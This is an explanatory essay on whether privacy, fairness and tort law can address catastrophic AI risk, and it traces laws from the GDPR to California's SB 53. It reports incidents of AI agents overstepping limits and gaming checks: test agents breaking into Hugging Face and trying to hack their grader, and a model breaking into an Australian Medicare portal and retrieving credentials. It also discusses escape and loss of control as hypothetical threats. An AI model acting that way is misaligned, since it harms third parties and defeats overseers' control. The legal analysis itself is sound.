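# Does catastrophic AI risk require new law beyond privacy and fairness rules?

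## How did AI law move from privacy and fairness to catastrophic risk?

Until about 2022, AI law dealt mostly with personal data and discrimination: what a company may do with information about people, and whether software that sorts job or loan applicants treats some groups worse than others. Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted rules to address the risk that one of the most capable AI models will contribute to mass death, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether the older law could have handled such dangers, and about whether the extreme case, human extinction, justifies powers over private companies that no earlier AI law contained.

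### The basic terms

Privacy law governs the collection and use of information about identifiable people. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It lets people see the data a company holds on them, have errors corrected, and often have a human review a serious decision that a computer made alone, such as refusing a loan. Fairness law is anti-discrimination law as courts and agencies apply it to automated decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters. An employer can break it unintentionally if its screening software rejects women far more often than men and the employer has no good business reason for using the software.

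Catastrophic risk has a statutory definition, which California supplied in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53. The wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

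- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only harm from a single incident. A thousand frauds of $2 million each, all committed with help from the same model, would total more than $1 billion but fall outside the definition if each counts as a separate event. The definition also excludes harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

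Extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, is the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, and the harm would be irreversible. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum level of harm but no higher tier, so an accident that seriously injures 51 people falls into the same legal category as an event that kills everyone.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those in later rounds of training. A company can estimate that figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

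Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop or correct it. California's legislators used the phrase in SB 53 without defining it.

### Data and bias, to 2022

The rules of the 2010s grew out of concrete complaints. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a program that scored how likely a criminal defendant was to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis, and statisticians argued about which measure of fairness was right, but they were all working from the same few thousand records.

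Lawmakers responded with rules of the same kind. In 2021 New York City's council passed a law requiring employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. That year the European Commission also published its first draft of the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by their use, put hiring and credit scoring in a high-risk class, and had no chapter on general-purpose models.

### The letter, the statement and Bletchley

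OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

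People mostly remember the letter for the pause, which never happened. Its other proposals resemble later legislation. They included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, certification, and liability for harm. The signatories also wanted developers to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which would put the burden of proof on the company and apply the standard used in criminal trials. None of the American state laws that followed goes that far.

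In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading laboratories. Meta's leaders did not sign it. The statement gives no argument and asks for no particular law, which probably helps explain why so many people could sign it. It shows that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but not how large they thought it was. Critics immediately objected that society should first deal with existing AI bias, as TechTarget reported, and the dispute has continued since.

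Governments took up catastrophic risk that autumn. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers to report large training runs to the federal government. Days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but it led to voluntary promises. The most important was the pledge that leading developers made around the Seoul summit of May 2024 to publish their own rules for handling severe risks. California's legislators later cited such published rules as existing industry practice and made them compulsory.

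### SB 1047 and its veto

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, introduced SB 1047, the first serious attempt to address catastrophic AI risk in binding American law. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent what Wiener called critical harm. This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a loosely supervised model; and other harms of similar gravity.

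The bill stood out for how early its duties began. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year and had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Firms that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough of it to train a covered model, and be able to cut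 them off.

The fines were more modest than this suggests. For a violation that harmed someone or threatened public safety, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order against the company. No official would have had a suspension power, meaning the authority to halt training, release or use without going to a judge.

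Hinton, Bengio and Musk backed the bill. OpenAI, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the bill's premise that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the view that California should not regulate national security risks. He objected to the bill's threshold of size and cost, which he wrote would miss small specialised models that might be just as dangerous and would give the public a false sense of security. It would also burden a large model's most basic functions, while ignoring whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

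Those last criteria come from privacy and fairness law. They make sense for a hiring tool, where the danger depends on what the employer does with it, but much less sense for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because that model is dangerous in the hands of any customer who can get past its safeguards. The point about small models is stronger, and the legislature later conceded it when it warned in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

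### From Paris to the state statutes

International politics then moved away from AI safety. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later, France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris and named it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

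The American states went ahead regardless. Newsom had asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI, and their advice shaped SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States and SB 1047 as its stricter forerunner. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised, so he is unlikely to have objected to the threshold alone.

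The milder law, SB 53, responds to what *Trust but Verify*, a paper by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can build on. A California Assembly committee analysis made the sharper argument that if legislators wait, mitigation might no longer be possible after a sudden leap in capability.

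Other legislatures followed. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states now have such laws: California, New York and Illinois. In *United States*, a survey of the field, the lawyer Tam writes that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and that Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting. European negotiators had meanwhile added duties to the AI Act for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none.

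### The developers ask to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive cited the incident as one of two reasons to slow the whole industry down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought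 could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

Amodei still rejected the 2023 pause letter. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology in bacteria. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and he asked governments to require it of the company's rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The forecast of six to twelve months is his own worry, and he gave no calculation for it, but the incident behind it is documented.

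Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for the plan, and that Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. Trump refused to slow down. In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The sharpest criticism concerned who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei meant what he said, but pointed out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines, and that evaluators paid a fraction of Anthropic's salaries would sooner or later apply for jobs there. He also repeated a point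 from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more with its existing powers. Karpf and Amodei both want the evaluators backed by government compulsion, but they disagree about whether the industry should design the rules.

The essay also showed that existing law may stand in the way of a precaution, as well as leave a gap. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may violate antitrust law, and Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising laboratories on this problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

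Since then the federal government has kept to voluntary measures, including a White House accord with leading AI companies, while others have drafted binding ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that uses California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and would override (preempt) some state laws. California published recommendations for further legislation on 18 November. They include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

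### What the new framing changes in law

When a bank uses software to refuse a loan, there is an applicant, a decision, a date and a reason that the bank can be made to give. A frontier statute has no such decision to start from, because it attaches duties to what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way yet. Capability is much harder to prove than a refusal, since two competent testers can examine the same model and disagree.

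Fairness law and the frontier statutes also regulate different parties. Fairness law applies mainly to the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, such as a bank, employer or landlord. The deployer knows its applicants and can change its procedure, but it cannot retrain the model or judge whether the model would help to make a weapon. Only the developer can do that, so the frontier statutes apply to the developer, and in California they also cover the developer's internal use of the model.

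Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way an auditor can measure unfair lending. A bank makes thousands of loan decisions a year, so an auditor can compare the rates at which it refuses men and women, find a gap, order a change and measure again. By contrast, Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that the incidents AI laboratories had disclosed involved neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. Supporters of new law therefore have to argue from near misses, laboratory tests and theory. Opponents can fairly reply that no one has shown how likely a catastrophe is, though the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the safety of systems that did not exist a year ago.

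### Five questions and three cases

Given these differences, five questions help to judge whether a body of law can deal with catastrophic AI risk.

1. Can it act before harm occurs? Before-the-fact rules require precautions, while after-the-fact rules punish or compensate once the damage is done. Punishment works best for harms that recur, because one company's fine teaches the others. After an extinction there is nobody to sue and nobody to learn. The price of acting early is that regulators must choose precautions before they know which ones work.

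2. Can it reach training and internal use? The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and recursive self-improvement would take place inside a company's own offices. A law that begins to apply when a product goes on sale, or when software makes a decision about a customer, would miss both.

3. Can it protect a public with no identified victim? Courts normally wait for a person who has suffered an injury. Before a catastrophe everybody carries a share of the risk and no individual has an injury to show, so some public authority needs the right to act for all of them.

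4. Can it obtain the developer's evidence? The test results, the logs and much of the expertise sit with the company. An authority without access to them has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

5. Can it impose a sanction that matters when the loss exceeds the developer's assets? Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it would owe. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $50 billion of harm or a hundred times as much, and past that point the threat of liability stops growing. Wiener's bill dealt with one version of the problem by telling courts to look through corporate structures that a developer had set up to dodge liability.

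This question is too easy to answer in the abstract, so it helps to test answers against three cases. The cases roughly match the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

In case A, a user gets a model's help with a biological weapon. Every legal system can punish the user if he survives and the police find him. The developer's liability is harder to establish, because the developer did not intend the harm and may have trained the model to refuse.

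In case B, an AI agent under test breaks into other companies' systems, as has already happened. No employee picked the victims, a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person, and the damage so far has been far below any catastrophic threshold. Case B therefore tests how a body of law can respond to a warning sign.

In case C, a developer irreversibly loses control of a system. This has never happened, and some researchers doubt that it ever will. If the system has copied itself onto computers the developer does not own, a court can still order the developer to shut it down, but the developer will be unable to comply.

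## Can privacy and fairness law prevent a catastrophe?

In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division said in a joint statement that existing law applies to automated systems just as it applies to other business practices. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, added that there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books. She was right, but a law that applies to a company may not cover the danger the company creates. Whether privacy and fairness law could prevent a catastrophe depends on what has to happen before anyone can invoke it.

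### How privacy law works

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six permitted grounds, called lawful bases, for anything it does with personal data. Developers that collect text from the public internet usually rely on "legitimate interests". They must name a genuine interest and show that they need the data to pursue it and that the interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. This requirement applies from the moment the company collects the data, so it covers training long before any release.

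Canadian regulators have applied a similar test to training. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found that OpenAI had collected too much information to train ChatGPT, potentially including details of people's health and political views, according to the Insurance Institute's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT probe finds* (2026). But they accepted that the company's purposes in building ChatGPT were appropriate. They asked, among other things, whether a reasonable person would approve of the purpose, according to Scassa's *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026). In theory, that question could rule out a model built to design weapons, but a general assistant has an innocent purpose, whatever else it can do. Scassa also notes that the investigation took almost three years, by which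 time OpenAI had long since replaced the models the investigation started with.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The company describes what it will do with the data, explains why it needs to, assesses the risks and lists its precautions. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the processing.

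Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, classes impact assessments as risk regulation, which is meant to reduce future harm to society instead of compensating individuals afterwards. That is the right approach for a catastrophe. But she puts them at the light-touch end of a range that extends to licensing, and points out that risk regulation is usually based on the assumption that the technology will go ahead and only needs adjusting. Two Stanford researchers, Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt, as summarised by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, call such assessments a "bureaucratic hurdle with no teeth" because regulators typically lack effective enforcement powers. That criticism is too harsh on the GDPR, under which a company that skips the assessment risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

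Article 22 limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The EU's highest court read it broadly in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself count as a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the article still covers only decisions about a person, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus. King and Meinhardt argue that most AI systems may fall outside such rules for this reason. Australia's version requires less. From 10 December 2026, companies' privacy policies must mention automated decisions that use personal information and may significantly affect people, according to the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).

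To enforce these rules, European authorities can demand a company's records, enter its premises, and temporarily or permanently ban it from processing data. For the most serious violations, they can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante saw no legal ground for collecting personal data en masse for training. It also objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected, that ChatGPT produced false statements about them, and that nothing kept out children under 13. OpenAI cut off Italian users within about a day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding a privacy notice, a way for people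 to object to their data being used in training, and an age check.

This was effectively a power to suspend, and it worked faster than almost any lawsuit. Even SB 1047 would not have given California officials as much power.

But the order had little effect on the model. Customers elsewhere kept using it, OpenAI kept developing new ones, and none of the changes that satisfied the Garante made ChatGPT less able to do something dangerous. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose developer had already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Such an order can close a company's service in one country but can't recall downloaded copies of the model.

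### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have gone further in one respect, by making companies destroy models. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures after misleading them about its use of the technology. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. A year later the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The FTC used its consumer-protection powers in both cases and, against WW, also a children's privacy statute. In December 2024 European authorities said that they too could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

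Having to delete a model can hurt a company more than a fine, because the company can't pay to keep the model. But the order was based on how the company obtained its data. Face recognition for photo albums was not a threat to anyone's life, and privacy law would let a developer keep a model that might kill people if the developer had respected everyone's privacy.

### How disparate impact works

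American fairness law covers unintentional discrimination through the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised for employment in 1971. Applicants must first show that a selection method excludes one group much more often than another. The employer must then show that the method relates to the job and that the business needs it. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying another method that would work as well with a smaller disparity.

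Federal agencies have used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule since 1978 to decide whether a gap in selection rates is large enough to matter. Suppose that software selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.67. That is below 0.8, so the agencies would treat it as evidence of disparate impact. The software would have to select at least 48 women to pass.

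The size of the groups matters too. With ten applicants in each group, selecting six men and four women gives the same ratio, but software that tossed a coin for each applicant would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With a hundred in each group, coin tosses would produce a gap of at least 20 percentage points in fewer than 1% of cases.

The disparate impact calculation compares the rates at which a protected group and another group are selected. A model that gave every customer the same help with a pathogen would have a ratio of 1 and pass. A pandemic would probably kill older people at higher rates, but the doctrine covers decisions by employers, lenders and landlords, so it would not apply to a terrorist's attack. The federal government has also pulled back from enforcing disparate impact rules since 2025.

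### The tools against the five questions

| Tool | Acts before harm? | Reaches training and internal use? | Protects a public with no identified victim? | Obtains the developer's evidence? | Sanction matters when the loss exceeds the developer's assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Yes | Yes, if it involves personal data | Only the people whose data the company uses | Yes, if the regulator asks | No, the fine has a ceiling |
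| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes, if it involves personal data | Disputed (see below) | The company writes it, and the regulator can demand it | No, the fine has a ceiling |
| Limits on automated decisions | Partly | Rarely | No, there must be a decision about someone | Only about that decision | No, the fine has a ceiling |
| Ban on processing | Yes | Yes, if it involves personal data | Yes, without waiting for a complaint | Yes | Yes, if the company can still comply |
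| Model deletion | Yes, after a data violation | Yes | Yes, after a data violation | Yes, through the investigation | Yes, unless copies exist |
| Disparate impact | Usually not | No, it needs a selection | No, it needs a disadvantaged group | In litigation | No, mainly back pay and a change of method |

Bans and deletion orders do best on the last question because, unlike fines, they don't depend on how much the company can pay. A developer with a turnover of $25 billion would face a GDPR fine of at most $1 billion. That is California's threshold for catastrophic damage, and a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions that Amodei fears. For privacy law, nearly every yes in the table also depends on personal data, and the three test cases show how much that matters.

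### Case A: help with a weapon

A model that can help with a biological weapon probably learned the relevant science from papers and textbooks, which contain little personal data beyond the authors' names. A regulator could object to the developer's lawful basis for using personal data and make it remove names and medical details from the training data, but the model would still be just as good at virology. Article 22 and disparate impact rules wouldn't apply, because helping with a weapon doesn't involve making a decision about a person or selecting among people. A ban or a deletion order might remove the danger, but only if the developer happened to have mishandled personal data as well.

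Privacy law can even make a catastrophe harder to prevent. To catch a user who is planning an attack, a developer has to scan conversations, keep some of them and perhaps check identities. The GDPR allows this if the developer has a good reason, but the developer has to justify how much it reads and how long it keeps the conversations.

### Case B: the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia put this question to a real test in 2026. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model, and one of its tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service,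 a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out this timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

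OpenAI's account also changed. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials, but its later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Services Australia could inspect its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of the training run.

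Australian officials said the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems with personal information, Anews reported. If so, the incident fell largely outside Australia's Privacy Act, which covers only personal information. The same limit decided a case in July 2025, when the privacy commissioner took no action against a radiology company that had shared patients' scans with an AI developer without consent (Kind, 2025, *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*). InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* explains that the company had removed enough identifying detail for the scans to no longer count as personal information.

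The Act's duty to report a data breach also falls on the organisation that holds the data. If the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia, the victim, would have had to report the breach, but OpenAI, the intruder, would not. Australia's largest breaches followed this pattern. After criminals took the records of about 9.7 million customers (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026) of the health insurer Medibank in 2022, the information commissioner sued Medibank over its security.

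The privacy regulator seems to have played no part in the response to the OpenAI incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the agencies that ran the government's rapid review, including the signals intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute, but not the privacy regulator. Press accounts mention no privacy investigation or penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but that is a journalist's description, and no court has ruled on the question. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

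If the portal had held patient records, the commissioner could have investigated OpenAI itself, because the Privacy Act forbids companies from collecting personal information by unlawful or unfair means. So whether privacy law allowed an investigation of OpenAI depended on what happened to be stored on the server. The agent's readiness to break in, which is the warning sign that matters for a catastrophe, would have been the same either way.

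Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised a new AI safety regulator and a duty for AI companies to report breaches by their agents, in legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome such a duty, and acknowledged that for now they can choose whether to tell anyone about a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The text of the review that Bot Mutiny quotes recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting.

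### Case C: loss of control

Before a developer loses control of an AI system, a data protection authority could ban a training run that uses personal data unlawfully. But the training behind recursive self-improvement could rely on computer code and machine-generated problems, and include very little personal data. After the developer loses control, a ban would be useless, because the GDPR binds whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and the developer would no longer be making those decisions.

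European privacy law might require a developer to report an AI model's escape. A model trained on personal data may have memorised some of it, and European authorities do not accept that such models are always anonymous. If a model of this kind copied itself onto outside computers, the escape would arguably be a personal data breach, which the developer must normally report to the regulator within 72 hours. That duty was written for incidents such as the theft of customer lists, but the regulator would still learn of the escape.

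### The argument from the right to life

The best case for stretching privacy law to cover catastrophic risk rests on Article 35 of the GDPR, which refers to the "rights and freedoms of natural persons" and not only to privacy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to life, and the GDPR's preamble lists physical damage among the harms that processing can cause. A frontier developer processes personal data on a huge scale with new technology, so it will usually need to carry out an impact assessment. If its model might help to kill thousands of people, the argument goes, the developer must record and reduce that risk. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the data protection authority before training begins, and the authority could refuse. On this reading, Europe has had something close to a licensing system for dangerous models since 2018.

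Article 35's list of required contents mentions only risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the company processes, but this is a weak objection. A model trained on much of the public internet has processed data about a large share of humanity, and a pandemic would endanger those people.

Causation is a much harder problem. The preamble concerns damage that results from processing personal data. If the developer removed every name, address and photograph from the training data, the model would be just as capable in virology, so it is hard to argue that the personal data created the danger. A court might still find it enough that the processing as a whole produced a dangerous model. Developers could then avoid the duty by filtering out personal data, which would cost money without making the model safer. The duty would never cover a biological model trained only on viral genomes.

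The guidelines on impact assessments that European authorities adopted in 2017 lend the argument a little support. The guidelines allow for the possibility that rights other than privacy may be relevant, and their examples include free speech and freedom of movement, but not life. The GDPR itself does mention protecting life, but as a lawful ground for processing data, for instance when a hospital needs an unconscious patient's records.

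Even if a court accepted the argument, the decision would fall to a regulator poorly equipped to make it. The company writes the assessment and need not publish it. A data protection authority, staffed mostly by lawyers and data specialists, would have at most fourteen weeks to judge whether a model that does not exist yet could help someone make a pathogen. The argument justifies asking developers to cover catastrophic risks in their assessments, but an authority that used it to try to stop a large training run would probably lose.

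### What these laws can lend

Privacy and fairness regulators have spent years learning to investigate technology companies, and that experience is useful whatever the danger. The Garante showed that an authority can act within days. The FTC's orders typically last twenty years, so its staff have practice checking whether companies keep their promises. Documentation duties also help, because investigators can reconstruct a decision only if someone wrote it down. Kaminski cites a banking precedent, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance, which called for critical analysis at every stage of a model's life, starting with its data. A regulator could ask for the same analysis of a frontier model before release.

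Audits are harder to adapt to general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why they worked for older systems. A hiring program has one task and accepts a limited range of inputs, so an auditor knows what to measure and can cover the uses that matter. A second auditor with the same data can repeat the test and get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task, and people can use it in far more ways than anyone can test. Evaluators therefore measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores may be poor predictors of what the model does in practice. A test for dangerous biological knowledge has a clearer target, but a model that fails it may later pass if someone finds a better way to prompt it.

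Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should target uses and their effects, because rules for whole models must rely largely on technical measures such as computing power, which are poor proxies for many harms. This is persuasive for hiring and lending. In case A, however, the use is already a crime, and the criminal will not carry out an impact assessment. Under their approach, regulators would look for others in the supply chain who can prevent the harm, which for a pathogen might include the companies that sell synthetic DNA. In case C there may be no user and no supply chain, so the developer would have to take the precautions.

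## Can liability for damage make developers careful enough?

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. Unlike privacy and fairness law, it does not depend on personal data or on a decision about an individual, so it can apply to an AI model that helps start a pandemic or breaks into a hospital's computers. It should also encourage precautions, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on what claimants can prove and how much the company can pay.

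### What a claimant must prove

Under negligence, the general rule, the claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that courts compensate that kind of injury. Lack of reasonable care is often the hardest to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that the claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that declining to build the system does not count. If a developer used every known technique to control a model and still lost control of it, the claim would probably fail.

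The developer's own safety documents may help the claimant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts measure negligence against reasonable practice, not just common industry practice. A company that published a rule for securing its test environments and then ignored it would have a weak defense.

In case A, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, not the model. Courts tend to reject that argument when the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that tests whether its models help with weapons can hardly say it did not foresee such a crime. In case B, the damage may not be compensable. Courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and a company whose servers an agent has broken into may have suffered little else.

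Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, but he wants judges to extend it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that they award compensation for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. He would also let a claim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime. Both changes would help the victims in case B. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

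Under product liability, the claimant must prove that a company sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. If a brake leaves the factory with a bolt missing, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. When the complaint concerns the design, though, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which raises many of the same questions as a negligence claim.

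National Law Review's *OpenAI–Anthropic inquiries could alter AI development* lists questions courts would still have to settle, including whether an AI agent is a product or a service and what counts as a defect in software designed to act on its own. A model that escapes during an internal test raises a further problem, because the developer has not sold it to anyone. Ramakrishnan counts internal deployment among the limits on product liability's scope.

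Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities removes the need to prove carelessness or a defect. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from blasting with dynamite. The claimant must still show that the activity is abnormally dangerous and that the injury resulted from what makes it dangerous. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care.

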